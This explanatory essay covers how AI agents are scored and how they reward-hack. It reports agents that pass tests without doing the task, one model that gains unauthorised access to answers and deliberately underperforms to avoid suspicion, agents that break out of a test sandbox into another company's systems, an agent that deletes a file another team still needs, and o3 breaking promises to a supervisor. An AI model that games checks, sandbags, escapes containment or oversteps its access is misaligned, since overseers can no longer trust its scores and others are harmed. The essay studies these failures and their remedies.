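A success rate gives the same credit to an agent that solves a puzzle in 20 actions and one that takes 2,000. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles, therefore measures how efficiently an agent acts compared with people. A simple score of this kind divides the number of actions people take by the number the agent takes, up to a maximum of 1. If people take 20 actions and the agent takes 80, it scores 0.25. This measures how quickly the agent works out an unfamiliar task, but not how much computation each action takes.

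When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard software, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the software used with it.

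The research organisation METR scores agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This puts easy and hard tasks on one scale with an intuitive unit and, unlike a success rate, isn't capped at 100 per cent. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

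An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so it can't be relied on to work unsupervised for 27 hours. The length of task it can do reliably depends on how quickly its success rate rises as tasks get shorter. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of work, the agent would succeed 90 per cent of the time on tasks of about four hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. The 27-hour figure comes largely from software tasks with answers that can be checked, so it may not apply to work where success is harder to define.

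## Observed failures: a high score with the task undone

Sometimes an agent gets a high score without doing the task, because it has found another way to earn the reward. Researchers who average an agent's scores over many runs usually assume this hasn't happened. The best-known example is a boat in the video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

### CoastRunners

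In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for moving along the course. OpenAI trained an agent on those points, and it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. It still scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

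Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The points were a dense substitute for a reward for finishing the race. As with the reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal, the fault was that the agent lost no reward by going back to where it had been.

A success-only reward for finishing the race would have made circling worthless, but somebody still has to check for success.

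### Passing the tests without solving the task

For coding agents, the success-only check is often a set of tests the finished program must pass. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the tests contain ten lists. A program that only stores the ten correct answers gets the same score as one that can sort.

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1 per cent on a larger set of mostly software tasks. On the research tasks, the agent could read the code that calculated its score, which METR thought was a likely reason for the difference.

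It can be hard to decide whether an odd solution is cheating. Later in 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided this problem with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written instructions. No program that follows the instructions can pass, so every pass is cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. This is good evidence that GPT-5 will violate the instructions to pass the tests, but it doesn't show how often it does so when an honest solution is possible.

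*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses tasks closer to ordinary work. It plants loopholes in an existing set of coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. No person or language model has to spot the cheating, but the method covers only the planted loopholes.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. A programmer who got the same instruction would probably still understand that the program was supposed to work, even though making the tests the condition for acceptance arguably almost invites cheating.

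The cheating also spread, with 94 per cent of agents cheating after they saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. Because the experiments varied what the agents saw, they can show that exposure caused the difference.

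The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents cheated in cybersecurity tests, where an agent succeeds by finding a hidden string of characters. AISI counted a run as cheating if the agent went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, for example by searching the internet for a published answer. It did not prompt any model to cheat. A language model reviewed the runs and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of the five models, attempting to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, according to a Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

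The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most, in 62.8 per cent.

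| Study | Agents | Setting | Runs or agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 | Research tasks, scoring code visible | About 30% |
| METR | o3 | Mostly software tasks | Under 1% |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 | Tests contradict the instructions | 76% |
| Vaid | Six models | Told that passing visible tests is enough | 33% |
| AISI | Five models | Cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules | 7.8% to 14.1% |
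| Gray Swan | 20 models | Ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |

These rates don't form a trend, because the studies use different tasks and definitions. Within the Gray Swan tests, the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be luck. The order at the top is less certain, because second-placed GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 per cent of runs, only about 0.3 percentage points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates also vary widely between models from the same developer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, so a company's training methods don't always lead to the same rate of cheating.

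Even a low rate of cheating can matter during training. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly in 1 per cent of attempts and finds a shortcut in another 4 per cent. If both pass, four out of five successes are shortcuts, and GRPO reinforces them just as strongly as the honest solutions. If a better check catches 90 per cent of the shortcuts, two out of seven successes are still shortcuts. Honest solutions are rarer on harder problems, so the same rate of shortcuts makes up a larger share of the successes.

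Reinforcement learning does not always produce this behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which the researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next. In separate experiments that trained models on examples, GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily.

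### A wrong measure, a weak check or a tampered check

These failures look similar, since the score is high and the task undone, but they need different remedies. The task of writing a sorting program can illustrate three of them:

| What went wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The designer measured the wrong thing | The reward is for a short program, so the agent writes one that does nothing | Change the measure |
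| The designer chose the right measure but checked it badly | The program stores the answers to the ten tests | Use more tests, and keep some hidden |
| The agent interfered with the check | The agent changes the tests so that any program passes | Put the check out of the agent's reach |

CoastRunners counted points correctly, but points were the wrong measure because the boat could score them without finishing. In a similar Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This freed up space, but the instruction left out something that the person giving it took for granted.

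If a score measures the right thing but the test for it is weak, an agent can score high without doing the task only where the test has gaps. For example, an agent asked to write a sorting program can pass a test on ten fixed lists by storing the answers. If the test uses a hundred random lists instead, storing the answers no longer works, and the easiest way to pass may be to write a program that sorts.

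More tests don't help if the agent can change them or get hold of the answers. In one case Anthropic disclosed, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Because the model had the answers, a high score was no longer evidence of its ability. In July 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

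*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four small games with different loopholes built in, including a faulty proxy measure and a way for the agent to tamper with its reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This shows that training can produce such behaviour, but because the loopholes were put there on purpose, it does not show how often real training environments contain similar faults.

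### When optimizing a proxy lowers the true value

A proxy is a score that stands in for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. An unhackable proxy may give two policies the same expected return when one is truly better, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

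They prove that this is a very strong requirement. If the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. An example with three policies shows why:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
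| C | 10 | 6 |
| A or C, chosen by coin toss | 5 | 3 |

The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, so it would be unhackable if the agent could choose only among those three. But the coin toss has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than B, so switching from B to the coin toss is a hack. To rule out every such case, the proxy would have to be a rescaled and shifted version of the true return.

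This result is about what could happen, but an agent that fully maximizes the proxy in the table chooses C, which is also best by the true measure. Designers need to know when training actually goes wrong. "Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" (2023), by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, studies this question. The title refers to the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target.

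Suppose a coding agent has up to nine hours to work on a program. It spends x hours making the program work in general and y hours on the particular cases in the tests. The program's true value is 2x + y, while its test score is x + 2y. Both kinds of work help with both measures, but in different proportions. Training repeatedly changes x and y in whichever direction raises the test score fastest:

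| Stage | x | y | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early training | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| All nine hours in use | 3 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| Later training | 1 | 8 | 17 | 10 |
| Highest possible test score | 0 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

While the agent has spare time, it can do more of both kinds of work, and the two measures rise together. Once it has used all nine hours, it can raise the test score only by taking time away from general work. From then on, each extra point on the tests lowers the true value by a point. The agent would have produced the best program, worth 18, by spending all nine hours on general work.

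Karwowski and colleagues give a similar geometric explanation of the reversal, but they replace hours with how often a policy takes each action in each state. They treat the proxy and the true reward as two directions. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the proxy also raises the true return, until the agent reaches the limit of what is possible in its environment. It then has to move along that limit, which may lower the true return. In their experiments on small simulated environments, the true return eventually fell in about a fifth of cases.

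They also derive a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training is safe as long as the agent's direction stays within 90° − θ of the proxy. In the example, θ is about 37°, so the limit is about 53°. When the agent runs out of time and starts to trade general work for test work, its direction is about 72° from the proxy, so the rule stops training at a true value of 12, just before the decline. But a designer rarely knows how far the proxy might be from the true reward, and a cautious guess may stop training while the agent could still safely improve.

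A designer who tries the test score on weak agents may find that it tracks the true value perfectly, because those agents haven't reached the limit yet. The same proxy can become harmful with a stronger agent or longer training, which is another way in which the best reward depends on the agent.

### Does the agent come to want the reward?

An agent could collect points by circling in a lagoon without having any concept of points. In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner argued that people too easily assume that a trained agent wants reward. Training reinforces the actions that led to reward and the internal processes that produced them, but this does not automatically make reward the agent's goal.

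In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and often missed it. An agent pursuing reward would have looked for the coin, provided it had learned that the reward came from the coin.

Turner's argument doesn't rule out that training will produce an agent that seeks reward. A language model may have learned from its training data how companies train models, and in almost any training task it helps to work out what is rewarded by the grader, the program or model that scores the answers. Training could then reinforce this reasoning, like any other process that leads to high scores.

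Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour. This differs from reward hacking. A model can cheat on tests out of a narrow habit, and a reward-seeking model can behave perfectly well while good behaviour earns the most reward. Simply watching the model can't distinguish good intentions from reward-seeking in that case, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs:

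1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, that describe a grader with one preference and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, with the opposite preference.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each did what the grader was supposed to reward.

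Swapping the preferences separates the grader's influence from the model's own habits. For example, a model that always puts text in double quotes does so in both copies, so the difference is zero. The method also gave mostly correct answers on models the researchers had trained to please a particular authority, although it had trouble with the one trained to please users.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

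| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent is close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not make the model dishonest. The main change was that the model mostly kept its promises once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the leadership wanted the task finished.

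The pattern was similar for harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more strongly favored the grader over every other authority, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

The two copies differ only in the documents, so the experiment is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected behaviour. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the increase, because all the versions come from one training run. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none sufficient. The result doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, because the run left out safety training. It also doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval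 for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on a different model, Olmo 3, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. This course project is weaker evidence than the original study, but it suggests that such training doesn't always make a model seek reward.

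The variety of the training tasks may partly explain the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose, for example, that training consists of 1,000 successful attempts spread evenly across the environments, and that each success makes the strategy behind it 2 per cent more common relative to the others. A habit that works in only one environment gains only from successes there, while reasoning about the grader can gain from successes in all of them. Suppose also that this reasoning starts out a million times rarer than each habit. With two environments, each habit would get 500 successes and the reasoning would get 1,000, so the reasoning would gain on each habit by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, and still be 50 times rarer. With ten environments, each habit would get only 100 successes, so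 the reasoning would gain by a factor of 1.02⁹⁰⁰, or about 55 million, and end up 55 times more common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers also tested the framework on real training runs, which can show whether it correctly explains how traits spread. But its prediction about reward-seeking in a particular model still depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start and how well it competes with other strategies.

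Instead of seeking reward, a model can honestly attempt the task, which also works in every environment if the checks are good. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that could do well in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The essay mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers reduce the conflict between what they ask for and what they reward, for example by telling the model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable. A model motivated to follow instructions can then earn a high reward too, so training is less likely to favour one motivated only by the score.
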